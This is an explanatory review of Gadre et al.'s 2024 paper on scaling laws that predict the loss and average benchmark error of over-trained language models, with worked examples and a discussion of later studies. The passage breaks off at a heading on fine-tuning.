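# Gadre et al. (2024) on predicting the loss and benchmark performance of over-trained language models

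## What the paper asked and the 104 models it trained

*Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), by Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues, is a machine-learning paper about predicting how good a language model will be before it is trained. Its 25 authors, from Columbia University, the Toyota Research Institute, the University of Washington and elsewhere, trained 104 models and fitted two formulas to a few of those that took less compute. The first formula, the loss law, predicts a model's loss, which measures how well it predicts text. The second, the error law, uses that loss to predict the model's average error on a set of benchmarks. Gadre and colleagues posted the paper on 13 March 2024 and revised it on 14 June, and it appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2025. The models are all base models, which are trained to continue text but not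 to follow instructions. The largest has 6.9 billion parameters, which was small even in 2024.

### Scaling laws, loss and compute

Both formulas are scaling laws. A scaling law is an equation, fitted to measurements, that relates a model's performance to its size, the amount of text it trained on, or the computation used to train it. Developers want them because a large training run is too expensive to repeat. They test ideas on small models and use the fitted curve to guess which idea will still work best at full size.

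The usual measure of performance is the loss. A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at every position it assigns a probability to each possible next token. The loss, L, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over text that was not in the training data. Lower is better. Perplexity, exp(L), expresses the loss in a form that is easier to picture. A loss of 3.0 is a perplexity of about 20, the same as if the model had always divided its probability equally among 20 tokens, one of which was correct.

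Compute, C, is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOPs) in a training run. A standard approximation is C = 6ND, where N is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens. As compute grows, loss falls towards a floor, which is usually written as L(C) = E + λC^−α. E is the irreducible loss, which no amount of training removes because text is never fully predictable. The second term is the reducible loss, which shrinks as compute grows. It forms a straight line on a plot with logarithmic axes, which makes it easy to extrapolate to larger training runs.

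### Why developers over-train

A fixed amount of compute can train a large model on little text or a small model on a lot. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that, for the lowest loss, parameters and tokens should grow at about the same rate. That implies a roughly constant ratio, near 20 tokens per parameter in their set-up. Gadre and colleagues call this ratio the token multiplier, M = D/N, and take M = 20 as compute-optimal. In their runs, multipliers of 10, 40 and 80 also gave losses close to the best available for the compute.

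Over-training means training above the optimal multiplier, a usage that *xLSTM Scaling Laws* (2025) credits to Gadre and colleagues. The word is a little unfortunate because over-training is unrelated to overfitting. An over-trained model is better than the same model after less training, but worse than a bigger model trained with the same compute.

Developers accept that loss of quality because the smaller model is cheaper to run. *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (Sardana, Portes and colleagues, 2024) quantifies the trade-off. For a model with N parameters, training takes about 6N operations per token and running the finished model takes about 2N. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13B model (13 billion parameters) and expects users to put 2 trillion tokens through it. Running the 13B model on that many tokens takes 5.2 × 10²² operations, and running a 7B model takes 2.8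 × 10²². The 7B model needs a longer training run to reach the same quality, which offsets part of this saving, but the total for training and running is still 1.7 × 10²² operations (17%) lower. Gadre and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work, by Sardana and Frankle, and take its conclusion as given. They ask whether the results of over-training are predictable, rather than how much over-training is worthwhile.

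Developers had already moved to higher multipliers. Chinchilla 70B, the model that Hoffmann's group trained to test their rule, has a multiplier of 20, while Llama-2 7B, which Meta released in 2023, has one of 290. The conference version, Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2025), mentions Llama 3 8B, at about 1,900, as an outlier far beyond the multipliers tested. Llama 3 8B no longer looks like an outlier. Huang, Dwivedi and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Feedback Is a Compute and Data Amplifier*, checked 257 base models whose developers report both parameters and tokens. The median for ordinary (dense) models between 1B and 10B parameters was 1,040 tokens per parameter, counting repeated text. It was about 6,800 below 1B and 210 between 10B and 100B.

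A second reason to over-train is that many systems draw several answers to the same question and need only one to be right, and a smaller model can make more attempts with the same compute. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, fitted scaling laws that include the compute used for those attempts, and the best choice shifted to much smaller models with multipliers far above 20. They then trained some heavily over-trained models, which beat the compute-optimal ones when both used the same compute for sampling. All their models had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecast for large ones is a long extrapolation.

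### Two gaps in earlier scaling studies

Gadre and colleagues saw two mismatches between scaling research and how people build and choose models. First, most studies stayed near the compute-optimal ratio, while developers were releasing models trained well above it. Few researchers had checked whether a law that fits at M = 20 still holds at M = 600.

The studies also predicted loss, but users compare models by their scores on benchmarks, or downstream tasks, such as answering school science questions. Lower loss usually goes with better scores, but not reliably enough to be much help to someone deciding whether to spend a large budget. Earlier work had looked at how benchmark scores grow across public models, but Gadre and colleagues point out that those models differ in architecture, training code and data, so it is hard to tell what causes a difference in score. They therefore trained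 their own models with one codebase and one recipe.

### Choosing four small models

Before over-training any models, Gadre et al. had to find well-configured small models to extrapolate from. A badly configured small model has a higher loss than necessary, and a curve fitted to several of them could give badly wrong predictions.

Gadre and colleagues started with 130 architectures with 0.01B to 0.5B parameters, varying the width, the number of layers and the number of attention heads (parallel units that relate tokens to one another). Varying the batch size and the length of the learning-rate warm-up as well gave 435 configurations. They trained each one from scratch at M = 20, mostly on two public collections, RedPajama and The Pile. They did not vary the learning rate itself, because a normalisation step inside the attention layers made the models less sensitive to it.

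Gadre et al. then kept only the models with the lowest loss for their compute, measured on recent research papers, news articles and source code. Most of these followed a smooth trend, but those between 5.2 × 10¹⁶ and 5.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOPs had lower loss than the trend implied. The authors suspect this was an artefact of batch size, because they had used only powers of two and the models in this range took more optimisation steps than models just outside it. They dropped the range from the study.

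That judgement call was not obviously wrong, but it means the trend describes a cleaned-up set of small models. If the band had stayed in, the curve would have had a bump near its low-compute end, where a small shift can change a long extrapolation quite a bit.

They picked four of the remaining configurations, with 0.011B, 0.079B, 0.154B and 0.411B parameters, that closely tracked the whole set. A curve through these four also passed close to the results of 1.4B and 6.9B models at M = 20, which they had tuned in separate, smaller searches. So before testing either law, they had some evidence that the four configurations could help predict the results of larger models at the compute-optimal ratio, but they knew less about over-training.

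### From four configurations to 104 models

Gadre et al. then trained each of the four at eight multipliers (5, 10, 20, 40, 80, 160, 320 and 640). They did this separately on three public text collections to guard against a result peculiar to one of them. The collections were C4, an English-filtered web crawl with 138 billion tokens; RedPajama, with 1.15 trillion; and RefinedWeb, with 600 billion.

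Training four model sizes at eight values of the multiplier M on three text collections would take 96 runs. But no run repeated any text, and C4 has fewer than the roughly 263 billion tokens a 0.411B model needs at M = 640, so there were only 95. Gadre et al. also trained three more models on each collection: a 1.4B model at M = 20, another 1.4B model at the highest multiplier the text allowed (80 on C4, 320 on RefinedWeb, 640 on RedPajama), and a 6.9B model at M = 20. These nine models bring the total to 104.

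The range stops at 640 because of the same limits. To match Llama 3 8B's multiplier, a 1.4B model would have needed about 2.8 trillion tokens of fresh text, which was more than any public collection held at the time, and more compute than the team had.

Gadre et al. tuned hyperparameters, the settings that a developer fixes before training, only at M = 20, and reused them at other multipliers and on the three collections. This saved compute but probably left some of the over-trained models a little worse than they could have been. The experiments therefore test how predictable one fixed recipe is, which is slightly different from retuning for every multiplier.

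### Fitting runs and target runs

Gadre et al. fitted the loss law to only five of the 104 models, and the error law to those five plus a 1.4B model. The table gives each run's compute as C = 6ND. The totals come from the paper and differ slightly from the sums of these values because the parameter counts are rounded.

| Parameters (N) | Multiplier (M) | Tokens (D) | Compute (FLOPs) | Loss law | Error law |
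|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011B | 20 | 0.2B | 1.5 × 10¹⁶ | yes | yes |
| 0.079B | 20 | 1.6B | 7.5 × 10¹⁷ | yes | yes |
| 0.154B | 20 | 3.1B | 2.8 × 10¹⁸ | yes | yes |
| 0.411B | 20 | 8.2B | 2.0 × 10¹⁹ | yes | yes |
| 0.011B | 320 | 3.5B | 2.3 × 10¹⁷ | yes | yes |
| 1.4B | 20 | 28B | 2.4 × 10²⁰ | no | yes |
| **Total compute** | | | | 2.4 × 10¹⁹ | 2.7 × 10²⁰ |

Gadre et al. estimate that training the models takes about 100 hours on an A100, a data-centre chip, for the loss law and about 1,000 for the error law, though their figures for the individual models add up to nearer 800 for the error law. The 0.411B run uses over four-fifths of the compute for the loss law, and the 1.4B run uses about nine-tenths of the compute for the error law. The loss law's only data on over-training come from one very small model, the 0.011B run at M = 320.

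The laws had to predict the results of two main target runs, a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens and a 6.9B model trained on 138 billion. The 1.4B target has 3.4 times the parameters of the largest model used to fit the loss law, and its multiplier is twice the highest in that fit. The 6.9B target, at M = 20, requires extrapolation only in size, with about 17 times the parameters of that largest model.

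For the 1.4B target, 6ND is roughly 7.5 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 310 times the budget for the loss law and 28 times the budget for the error law. For the 6.9B target, it is 5.7 × 10²¹ FLOPs, about 240 and 21 times those budgets. The paper rounds these ratios to 300 and 20 for both targets, which overstates the loss law's ratio for the 6.9B target. The 6.9B run alone took 17,000 hours.

### Scoring a prediction

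Gadre and colleagues judge both laws by relative error, the gap between the predicted and measured values divided by the measured value. If a law predicts a loss of 2.52 and the measured loss is 2.50, the relative error is 0.8%. Unless they say otherwise, they measure loss on held-out text from C4, whichever dataset the model trained on.

Relative error makes a loss prediction look somewhat better than it is, because the denominator includes the irreducible loss, which no model can remove. If the irreducible loss in this example were 1.8, the same miss of 0.02 would be almost 3% of the 0.7 that training can still reduce. A small relative error in predicting loss is therefore not directly comparable to a small one in predicting benchmark error.

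The paper measures benchmark performance by top-1 error, the share of test items on which the model's first choice is wrong, averaged with equal weight over 17 tasks. Gadre et al. began with 46 tasks from MosaicML's public evaluation suite. On many of them, models this small did no better than guessing, and an average over such tasks would hardly change as models improved. So they kept a task only if at least one of their 0.154B models scored 10 percentage points or more above chance. That means 35% correct on a four-option test such as ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, and 60% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ. MMLU, a widely used exam covering many academic subjects, did not meet this threshold.

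The rule uses only small models' results, so the target runs could not influence which tasks counted. But it is a loose filter. One task it kept, Novel Concepts, has only 32 four-option questions, so a model passes with 12 right when guessing would average 8. With 24 models at the 0.154B size, one could easily do so by luck. HellaSwag, a test of choosing the most plausible continuation of a passage, counts twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without.

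## Predicting the loss of over-trained models

Gadre and colleagues based their loss law on a pattern in the small models' results. They plotted reducible loss against compute on logarithmic axes for the four small configurations at multipliers from 20 to 640, and drew one line through the models that shared a multiplier. The lines were nearly parallel on all three text collections, and more over-training raised the line. If reducible loss follows λC^−η, then η sets the slope of a line and λ its height, so over-training increased λ and left η almost unchanged.

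Because the lines are parallel, the penalty for over-training is the same percentage of reducible loss at every scale, so a developer can measure it in small runs and use it to forecast the loss of larger ones. If the slope changed with the multiplier, the penalty would grow or shrink with compute, and small runs would be a poor guide to it.

The paper's list of contributions credits Yair Carmon, one of the senior authors, with the original idea that parallel lines should appear, so the pattern was at least partly expected. The evidence for it is good but not conclusive, because each line runs through only four model sizes and a slow drift in slope would be hard to see.

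### Deriving the loss law

The starting point is a formula that Hoffmann's group had used for Chinchilla:

L(N, D) = E + AN^−α + BD^−β

The term AN^−α is the loss that comes from having a finite model, and BD^−β is the loss that comes from having finite text. Hoffmann's group found α and β to be roughly equal, so Gadre and colleagues set β = α. They then replaced N and D with compute and the multiplier. Since C = 6ND and M = D/N, it follows that N = √(C/6M) and D = √(CM/6). Substituting gives

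AN^−α = A · 6^(α/2) · M^(α/2) · C^(−α/2)

BD^−α = B · 6^(α/2) · M^(−α/2) · C^(−α/2)

Both terms now shrink with compute at the same rate. Writing η = α/2, a = A · 6^η and b = B · 6^η gives the loss law:

L(C, M) = E + (aM^η + bM^−η)C^−η

The multiplier appears only inside the bracket, which sets the height of the line. At fixed compute, a higher multiplier means a smaller model trained on more text. The smaller model raises aM^η, and the extra text lowers bM^−η.

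The paper also covers the case where α and β differ, but its wording needs careful reading. The exponent stays constant, at αβ/(α+β), only along lines that keep the multiplier at a fixed multiple of the optimum, which now changes with compute. Along a line of fixed M, reducible loss is instead a sum of two power laws with exponents α/2 and β/2, so the line bends slightly.

Hoffmann's group reported exponents of about 0.34 and 0.28. With those values, the slope at fixed M would always lie between 0.14 and 0.17, and the optimal multiplier would roughly double for every thousandfold increase in compute. The lines would look nearly parallel over the range in the paper, so the plot supports α ≈ β but doesn't establish that they are equal.

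### A worked example

For models trained on RedPajama and tested on C4 text, the fitted law is

L = 1.84 + (212 · M^0.136 + 367 · M^−0.136) · C^−0.136

The 1.4B target run has M = 640 and C = 7.5 × 10²¹. The bracketed term is 510 + 152, or about 663, and C^−0.136 is about 0.00106. Multiplying them gives a reducible loss of 0.70, so the predicted loss is 2.54. For the 6.9B target run, with M = 20 and C = 5.7 × 10²¹, the bracketed term is 319 + 244, or about 563, the reducible loss is 0.62 and the predicted loss is 2.46. The 6.9B run gets the lower loss with about a quarter less compute because it is not over-trained. Rounding in the published coefficients could shift either predicted loss by about 0.02.

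Holding compute at 7.5 × 10²¹ and changing only the multiplier M isolates the effect of over-training on loss. At M = 20, this budget would train a 7.9B model on about 158 billion tokens, with a predicted loss of 2.44. Raising M to 640 makes the model 5.7 times smaller and increases the loss by about 0.11, which is 18% of the reducible loss. Perplexity rises from about 11.4 to 12.7. Matching the 7.9B model's loss at M = 640 would take about 3.3 times the compute, with a 2.6B model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens.

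A rearrangement that is not in the paper shows how this cost depends on the multiplier. The bracket is smallest at M* = (b/a)^(1/2η), and its size relative to that minimum is

cosh(η · ln(M/M*))

The hyperbolic cosine is very flat near zero and then climbs. With the RedPajama coefficients, reducible loss is 1% above its minimum at M = 20, 5% above at M = 80 and 19% above at M = 640. Under this law, modest over-training barely raises the loss, and even heavy over-training raises it fairly little.

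The coefficients for the other two collections give almost the same penalty. The figures in the table come from the paper, except for the last column, which is calculated from the published coefficients.

| Training text | E | a | b | η | Fitted optimum M* | Rise in reducible loss from M = 20 to M = 640 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 | 1.51 | 141 | 190 | 0.121 | 3.36 | 18% |
| RedPajama | 1.84 | 212 | 367 | 0.136 | 7.42 | 18% |
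| RefinedWeb | 1.73 | 157 | 246 | 0.127 | 5.85 | 17% |

All three fits use the same test text, C4, so the irreducible loss E should be the same in each row, but it ranges from 1.51 to 1.84. The rows with a higher E also have a higher η, which suggests that the two constants trade off against each other in the fit. The individual constants are therefore uncertain, though the curve as a whole can still predict well.

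### How accurate the predictions were

On C4 text, the law predicted the loss of both RedPajama target runs with a relative error of 0.7%. This error is about 0.018 in loss, or between 2% and 3% of the reducible loss, and is comparable to misjudging the compute budget by about a fifth.

According to the scaling law, a forecast that ignored over-training and took the 1.4B target's loss from the M = 20 line would be wrong by about 4%. The 0.7% error is therefore a real improvement, though going from M = 20 to M = 640 changes the loss by only a few per cent. Errors on C4 were also low across the rest of the 104 models.

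The fit estimates four constants (E, a, b and η) from only five data points. Runs at a single multiplier determine only the sum aM^η + bM^−η, so the split between a and b depends entirely on the one over-trained run, an 11-million-parameter model. The most impressive thing about the result is that so little data was enough to predict the loss of a model more than 100 times larger, which is also a reason to want more tests.

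As one check, Gadre and colleagues refit the law to many other sets of up to 29 RedPajama models and predicted the 1.4B target's loss each time. Error tended to fall as the sets included more models and compute. The default five runs gave a lower error than that trend, so an arbitrary choice of five low-compute runs would probably have given an error above 0.7%.

Including an over-trained run in the fit seems to have been the right decision. *Scaling Inference-Efficient Language Models* (2025) reports that two scaling laws were less accurate on over-trained models when fitted without any.

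It is less clear whether one over-trained run is enough. Kricheli, Reid and colleagues (2026), in *Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation*, checked how well 24 published sets of fitting runs separate the effect of model size from the effect of data. They used a condition number, which is higher when the separation is weaker, and set the limit at 100. The five runs were close to this limit, scoring 94 when each multiplier counted equally and 108 when the runs were weighted individually. At that level, the split between the two effects can be about ten times as uncertain as their combined trend. The limit is a chosen cut-off, and Kricheli and colleagues regard most failures as a sign that the split is weakly determined, not that the fit is useless.

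Kricheli and colleagues also re-analysed public training runs, including all 104 from Gadre and colleagues. They fitted laws to subsets of runs with similar multipliers and to equally large subsets with more varied ones, then tested both on runs with the most extreme multipliers. Across five releases of fully trained models (984 runs), the relative error of the similar-multiplier fits rose by 40% for every tenfold gap in the measure of spread. In the 104-model suite alone, it fell by an estimated 42%, but that estimate comes from three groups of runs and has no confidence interval, so it is weak evidence either way. When Kricheli and colleagues added five more releases, consisting of checkpoints from partway through training, they could no longer detect the effect.

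### Where the predictions failed

The largest error that Gadre and colleagues report on text from the models' own training collections was 15.4%, for their main over-trained run, a 1.4B model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens. For this prediction they fitted the law to losses on held-out RedPajama text instead of C4, and the model did better than predicted. They suspect near-duplicates are the cause, because the more of a collection a model trains on, the more likely it is to have seen passages almost identical to the held-out ones.

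This is plausible, since the run used about 78% of RedPajama. But the longest 1.4B runs on C4 and RefinedWeb used similar shares of their collections, roughly 81% and 75%, without such a large error. The explanation works only if RedPajama contains more near-duplicates than the other two, or something else about the run contributed. The headline figure of 0.7% therefore depends on which text is used for testing. A developer who had tested on the training collection, as many earlier scaling studies did, would have found the forecast far less accurate.

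Gadre et al. also looked for cases where the scaling law fails by testing C4-trained models on text unlike their training data. This text covered 100 programming languages, the Penn Treebank (an old collection of English text in which a placeholder string replaces rare words) and a German version of C4. The C4 training set is filtered for English, so they expected it to contain little text of these kinds. The law's prediction errors were often high for the larger and more over-trained models on code and the Penn Treebank. On German, the errors stayed at or below 7.6% in the extrapolated range.

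The error on German is smaller, at 7.6%, but that is still about eleven times the error on C4 and larger than the whole effect of over-training in the worked example. Gadre and colleagues have no rule for telling in advance which kinds of text will have predictable loss. It is hard to guess one from these cases, because German would seem at least as foreign to an English model as the Penn Treebank.

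In a separate failure, models at the low multiplier M = 5 did not follow the trend of the others. Gadre et al. suggest that hyperparameters such as batch size and warm-up, which they had tuned at M = 20, may not suit such short runs.

At M = 5, the 0.411B and 0.079B models quite likely stopped training before the end of warm-up, the period when the learning rate climbs to its peak. With the batch size and other settings that Gadre et al. list, the 0.411B model would train for only about 1,960 steps, but its warm-up lasts 2,000. The 0.079B model would train for about 380 steps, with a warm-up of 400. If they kept those settings, we can learn little about under-training itself from the M = 5 results. Developers rarely train in this range now, although GPT-3 and Gopher, two large models from 2020 and 2021, had multipliers of only 1.7 and 1.1.

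### The conflict over the optimal multiplier

The fitted optima in the table lie between 3.36 and 7.42, but in the paper's own runs, values of M from 10 to 80 gave near-best losses and M = 5 was clearly worse. Gadre and colleagues attribute the mismatch to fitting the law only to models with M of at least 20 and tuning hyperparameters only at M = 20. The optima are thus extrapolated below the fitted range, into a region where the models were probably badly tuned.

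The optimum is also hard to locate because the loss curve is flat around it. Under the RedPajama fit, the loss changes by only about 0.005 between the supposed optimum of M = 7.42 and M = 20, so tiny errors in measured loss can shift the fitted minimum a long way. For the same reason, a wrong optimum has little effect on predictions near M = 20.

The figure of 20 tokens per parameter is best read as a reasonable convention for one set-up, since other groups find different optimal ratios. *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) reports ratios of around 10 to 12 on two collections of web text, with no clear trend as compute grew. In *(Mis)Fitting*, Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025) surveyed more than 50 scaling papers and found that changing the equation, the training set-up or the fitting method can alter a study's conclusions, including those about the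 optimal ratio.

### Tests at higher multipliers

The highest multiplier in the paper, 640, is now below the medians that Huang and colleagues found for models under 10B parameters, so a developer who applies the loss law to a typical small open model has to extrapolate. Google's open models Gemma 7B and Gemma 2 9B are moderately past the tested range, with multipliers of 857 and 889 based on the token counts that Roberts and colleagues give. At Llama 3 8B's multiplier of about 1,900, the law with the RedPajama coefficients predicts a reducible loss 30% above its minimum, but none of the paper's 104 models was trained at a multiplier that high, so the prediction is untested.

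Later work has tested whether the lines stay parallel at higher multipliers. Sardana and colleagues trained 47 models with 150M to 6B parameters and grouped them by multiplier in the same way. The lines were nearly parallel from M = 20 to M = 500. *xLSTM Scaling Laws* extends the range to M = 2,200, using both Transformers (the standard architecture, also used for the 104 models) and xLSTM, a recurrent alternative whose computation grows more slowly with text length. The slopes stayed about constant for both.

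This is encouraging, but *xLSTM Scaling Laws* fits these lines to total loss, with no irreducible term. The slope of total loss depends on how much of that loss is reducible, so a constant slope is not quite the same finding as a constant η.

The same work gets a better fit by adding an exponent to the loss surface, L = E + (AN^−α + BD^−β)^γ. If α = β, the lines stay parallel, because raising the reducible part of the loss to the power γ still gives a function of M multiplied by a power of C. The exponent does change the size of the penalty at each multiplier. The lines could therefore be parallel even if Gadre and colleagues chose the wrong form for the reducible part.

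Some evidence suggests that the loss law fails at extreme multipliers. Sardana and colleagues trained a 150M model at multipliers of up to 10,000, and its loss was still falling at the end. But when they fitted the original formula, with separate α and β, to runs with M of at most 100, it overestimated how much additional text would help at very high multipliers. Adding more extreme runs to the fit flattened the curves and changed the constants substantially, with E rising from 0.17 to 1.45. Even when fitted to all the data, no version matched the long 150M runs well. They concluded that the formula may not be flexible enough to describe both very small and larger models over such a wide range. The loss law is a special case of that formula with one fewer constant, so it can't fit the same data any better.

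Repeated text also complicates prediction at these multipliers. The loss law treats every token as new, but studies cited in *Sub-Scaling Laws* (2025) found diminishing returns from repetition. The law would probably predict too low a loss for a model trained on the same data several times.

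## Predicting average benchmark error from perplexity

To get from loss to benchmark scores, Gadre and colleagues fitted a second curve. They plotted the 17-task average error against loss on C4 text, and the models trained on each collection fell close to a smooth curve. The error law describes that curve:

Err(L) = ε − k · exp(−γL)

In terms of perplexity, the same curve is a power law:

Err(PP) = ε − k · PP^−γ

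The constant ε is the ceiling that predicted error approaches as loss increases. The subtracted term is the model's improvement on that ceiling, where k scales the improvement and γ controls how quickly it grows as perplexity falls. The fit for RedPajama-trained models has ε = 0.857, k = 2.21 and γ = 0.715, so halving perplexity multiplies the improvement by 2^0.715, or about 1.64.

A model that only guesses would have an average error of about 81%, five points below the ceiling. Nine of the 17 tasks offer a choice of answers, so guesses are sometimes right. The other eight require the model to produce the answer itself, and there guessing scores zero. The law predicts 81% error at a loss of about 5.4, roughly the predicted loss of the smallest run used in the fit, so the mismatch affects only models worse than any of those runs.

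Error also has a floor of ε − k · exp(−γE), because loss cannot fall below the irreducible loss E. With the published constants, this floor is 26% for models trained on RedPajama, 21% for RefinedWeb and 19% for C4. All three figures are for the same 17 tasks, and much of the spread probably comes from how poorly the fits determine E, so none of them is a good estimate of the best possible score.

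Although Gadre et al. call the relationship exponential decay, a given reduction in loss removes more error when the loss is already lower. On the RedPajama curve, lowering the loss from 3.5 to 3.0 removes 7.8 percentage points of error, and lowering it from 3.0 to 2.5 removes 11.1. Returns to compute still diminish, because each further drop in loss takes more compute than the one before. With M held at 20, a tenfold increase in compute from the 6.9B target's budget would remove 4.8 points of error, and another tenfold increase would remove 3.9.

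Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues used a simpler version of the formula in 2023, when they argued that apparent jumps in model ability come from the way benchmarks score answers. Suppose a model must get a sequence of ℓ tokens exactly right, and gives each correct token a probability of about 1/PP. The chance of getting all of them right is PP^−ℓ, so the error is 1 − PP^−ℓ. This is the error law with ε = k = 1 and γ = ℓ. For a five-token answer, lowering perplexity from 1.5 to 1.2 cuts the error from 87% to 60%.

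Gadre and colleagues instead fit all three constants to data, and the fitted values don't have the same literal meaning. Their γ of 0.715 is not an answer length, and they measure perplexity on web text rather than on the answers. Schaeffer's derivation makes the shape of the curve plausible for one kind of task, but the case for applying it to an average over 17 different tasks is empirical.

### From compute to error in three steps

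In the full method, Gadre et al. first fit the loss law to runs with known compute, multiplier and loss. They then fit the error law to pairs of measured loss and error. To forecast a new model's error, they put its compute and multiplier into the loss law and put the predicted loss into the error law.

For the 6.9B target trained on RedPajama, the first step gives a loss of 2.46. The second gives

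Err = 0.857 − 2.21 · exp(−0.715 × 2.46) = 0.476

so the forecast is that the model will get 47.6% of answers wrong, averaged over the tasks. The over-trained 1.4B target has a predicted loss of 2.54 and a predicted error of 49.8%.

### Accuracy on the 17-task average

The table gives the results for the three 6.9B models. The relative errors come from the paper, and the predicted values are calculated from its published coefficients. Rounding could shift the predicted benchmark errors by about half a point.

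| Training text | Predicted loss on C4 | Predicted benchmark error | Relative error | Relative error without the 1.4B fitting run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama | 2.46 | 47.6% | 0.05% | 10.64% |
| C4 | 2.29 | 48.2% | 0.14% | 0.42% |
| RefinedWeb | 2.42 | 46.5% | 2.94% | 15.79% |

For the 1.4B model trained on 900 billion RedPajama tokens, the relative error was 3.6%, or about 1.8 percentage points.

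The 0.05% figure, the paper's most quotable result, is mostly luck. It corresponds to a miss of about 0.02 percentage points. Changing a single answer on Novel Concepts, which has only 32 questions, moves the average by 0.18 points, nearly eight times as much. The loss forecast for the same model was also off by 0.7%, which alone would shift the predicted benchmark error by about 1% of its value. The second step must have introduced an almost equal error in the opposite direction to bring the final error down to 0.05%.

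For runs like these, it is more realistic to expect a prediction error of up to 3% or 4%, though four targets are too few to estimate it precisely. Predictions that accurate are still useful, because a developer who assumed that the 6.9B model would do no better than the 1.4B fitting run, whose average benchmark error on the RedPajama curve is about 56%, would have been wrong by roughly 17%.

The over-trained model's result is slightly worrying. Its loss forecast was also within 0.7%, which would change the predicted benchmark error by only about 0.9%, so most of the 3.6% miss must come from converting loss to benchmark error. One run can't show whether over-trained models generally deviate from the curve.

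### Why the 1.4B fitting run matters

Without the 1.4B run, the RedPajama forecast for the 6.9B model has a relative error of 10.64%, or about five percentage points, and the RefinedWeb forecast is worse. The C4 forecast barely changes. There is no obvious reason for this, and it may be luck too.

The likely explanation for the other two is that small models provide little information about the steep part of the curve. On RedPajama, the five runs that used less compute than the 1.4B run have predicted losses between 5.4 and 3.2, where the error law gives benchmark errors between 81% and 63%, while the target's loss is 2.46. The 1.4B run extends the fitted range down to a loss of 2.8, where models answer many more questions correctly. Gadre et al. also found, for both main targets, that predicting benchmark error to a given accuracy generally took more compute than predicting loss.

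### Other task sets and model rankings

Gadre and colleagues chose the 17 tasks themselves, so they checked whether the result depended on that choice. When they averaged over all 46 tasks, the relative errors for the 6.9B models stayed below 3%. This is reassuring, but the 46-task average is also a bit easier to predict, because it varies less when it includes tasks on which small models only guess.

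Gadre et al. also raised the threshold for selecting tasks from 10 points above chance. Relative errors stayed below 10% until the threshold reached about 35 points, and rose sharply at 40 and above. Predictions were fairly stable with only 6 of the 46 tasks left, so a few tasks can be enough if small models do well on them.

A developer often only needs to know which of several candidate models will be best. Gadre et al. ranked the nine models with at least 1.4B parameters by predicted and by measured error, and the rank correlation was 0.88, where 1 would mean identical orderings. But three of the nine were the 1.4B runs at M = 20, which had been used to fit the error laws. The nine also differ widely in compute, which makes part of the ordering easy to guess. Ranking many models trained with similar compute would be a harder and more useful test, but nine models are too few for that.

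### A separate curve for each training set

The constants in the error law depend on the training data. C4-trained models have the lowest loss on C4 text, as expected since the test text resembles their training data, but their benchmark error isn't correspondingly low. In the table above, the C4-trained model has the lowest predicted loss of the three but roughly the same predicted benchmark error as the RedPajama-trained one.

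Putting the C4 model's loss of 2.29 into the RedPajama error law gives a predicted error of 42.7%, about 5.5 points too low compared with the C4 law's prediction. When Gadre and colleagues measured loss on RedPajama or RefinedWeb text, the exponential shape held, but models trained on different data still did not all share one curve. They conclude that the error law needs a fresh fit for each training set, and that comparing models from different training sets by a single loss can mislead.

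This means that trying out new data takes a lot of compute. In *Loss-to-Loss Prediction*, Brandfonbrener, Anand and colleagues (2024) offer a way to save some of that compute. Suppose a developer has fitted a scaling law and trained a large model on one dataset, and wants to know what a different dataset would have given. Instead of starting again, the developer can predict losses on the new dataset from losses on the old one. They report that, in a test with only eight runs on ProofPile 2, a mathematical collection, this method can do better than fitting a new law to those eight runs alone.

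The loss law suggests why this could work. At a fixed multiplier, models trained on dataset 1 follow L₁ = E₁ + λ₁C^−η₁, and models trained on dataset 2 follow the same form with their own constants. Eliminating C gives

L₂ = E₂ + K · (L₁ − E₁)^(η₂/η₁)

where K is a constant. The many runs on the first dataset fix E₁ and the shape of the old curve, so the new runs have less to determine. But this replaces only the first half of the chain. The developer still needs benchmark results from models trained on the new data to convert loss into error.

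### Predicting accuracy directly from compute

Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, argue for skipping loss altogether. At a fixed multiplier of 20, they model a benchmark's accuracy Q as

−log Q = A / C^α

For multiple-choice tasks, they first rescale accuracy so that guessing scores 0 and a perfect model scores 1. The formula has only two constants per benchmark and can produce the S-shaped curves they saw in their data.

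Their experiments are much larger than those of Gadre and colleagues, with 130 runs that train models of up to 17 billion parameters on up to 350 billion tokens of mixed web text, code and mathematics. They tested 12 benchmarks separately. For the main comparison, they fitted each method to runs of up to 6 × 10²¹ FLOPs and predicted the results of runs with up to 6.7 times as much compute.

The direct law predicted accuracy with a mean relative error of 2.0%. Two-stage methods first predict a loss-like measure, then convert it to accuracy. Their error was 6.7% when the conversion used a straight line and 6.4% when it used a logistic curve. Krajewski and colleagues say these errors are larger because the second stage amplifies any mistake in the first.

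Compounding is a real risk, but the choice of conversion curve may also be part of the explanation, because on average the two-stage curves fitted the training runs less well (R² of 0.94 and 0.97, against 0.99). The size of the direct law's advantage is also uncertain. In a separate test with the same compute cut-off, Krajewski and colleagues report an average error of 4.7% for the direct law over the 12 benchmarks.

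They also didn't test the exponential error law or an average over tasks, so their result doesn't show that the chain in Gadre et al. is inaccurate. In that chain, a 0.7% error in predicting loss becomes an error of only about 1% in predicting benchmark performance. Their result does show that going through loss is not obviously necessary, at least when the developer keeps the data and training recipe fixed.

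For over-trained models the direct approach has had a narrower test. Krajewski and colleagues extended it to

−log Q = A / N^α + B / D^β

and held out the runs with the most compute and those at their highest multiplier, 160. The mean relative error on these was 6.4%. Gadre and colleagues went up to a multiplier of 640.

### Fine-tuning after over-training

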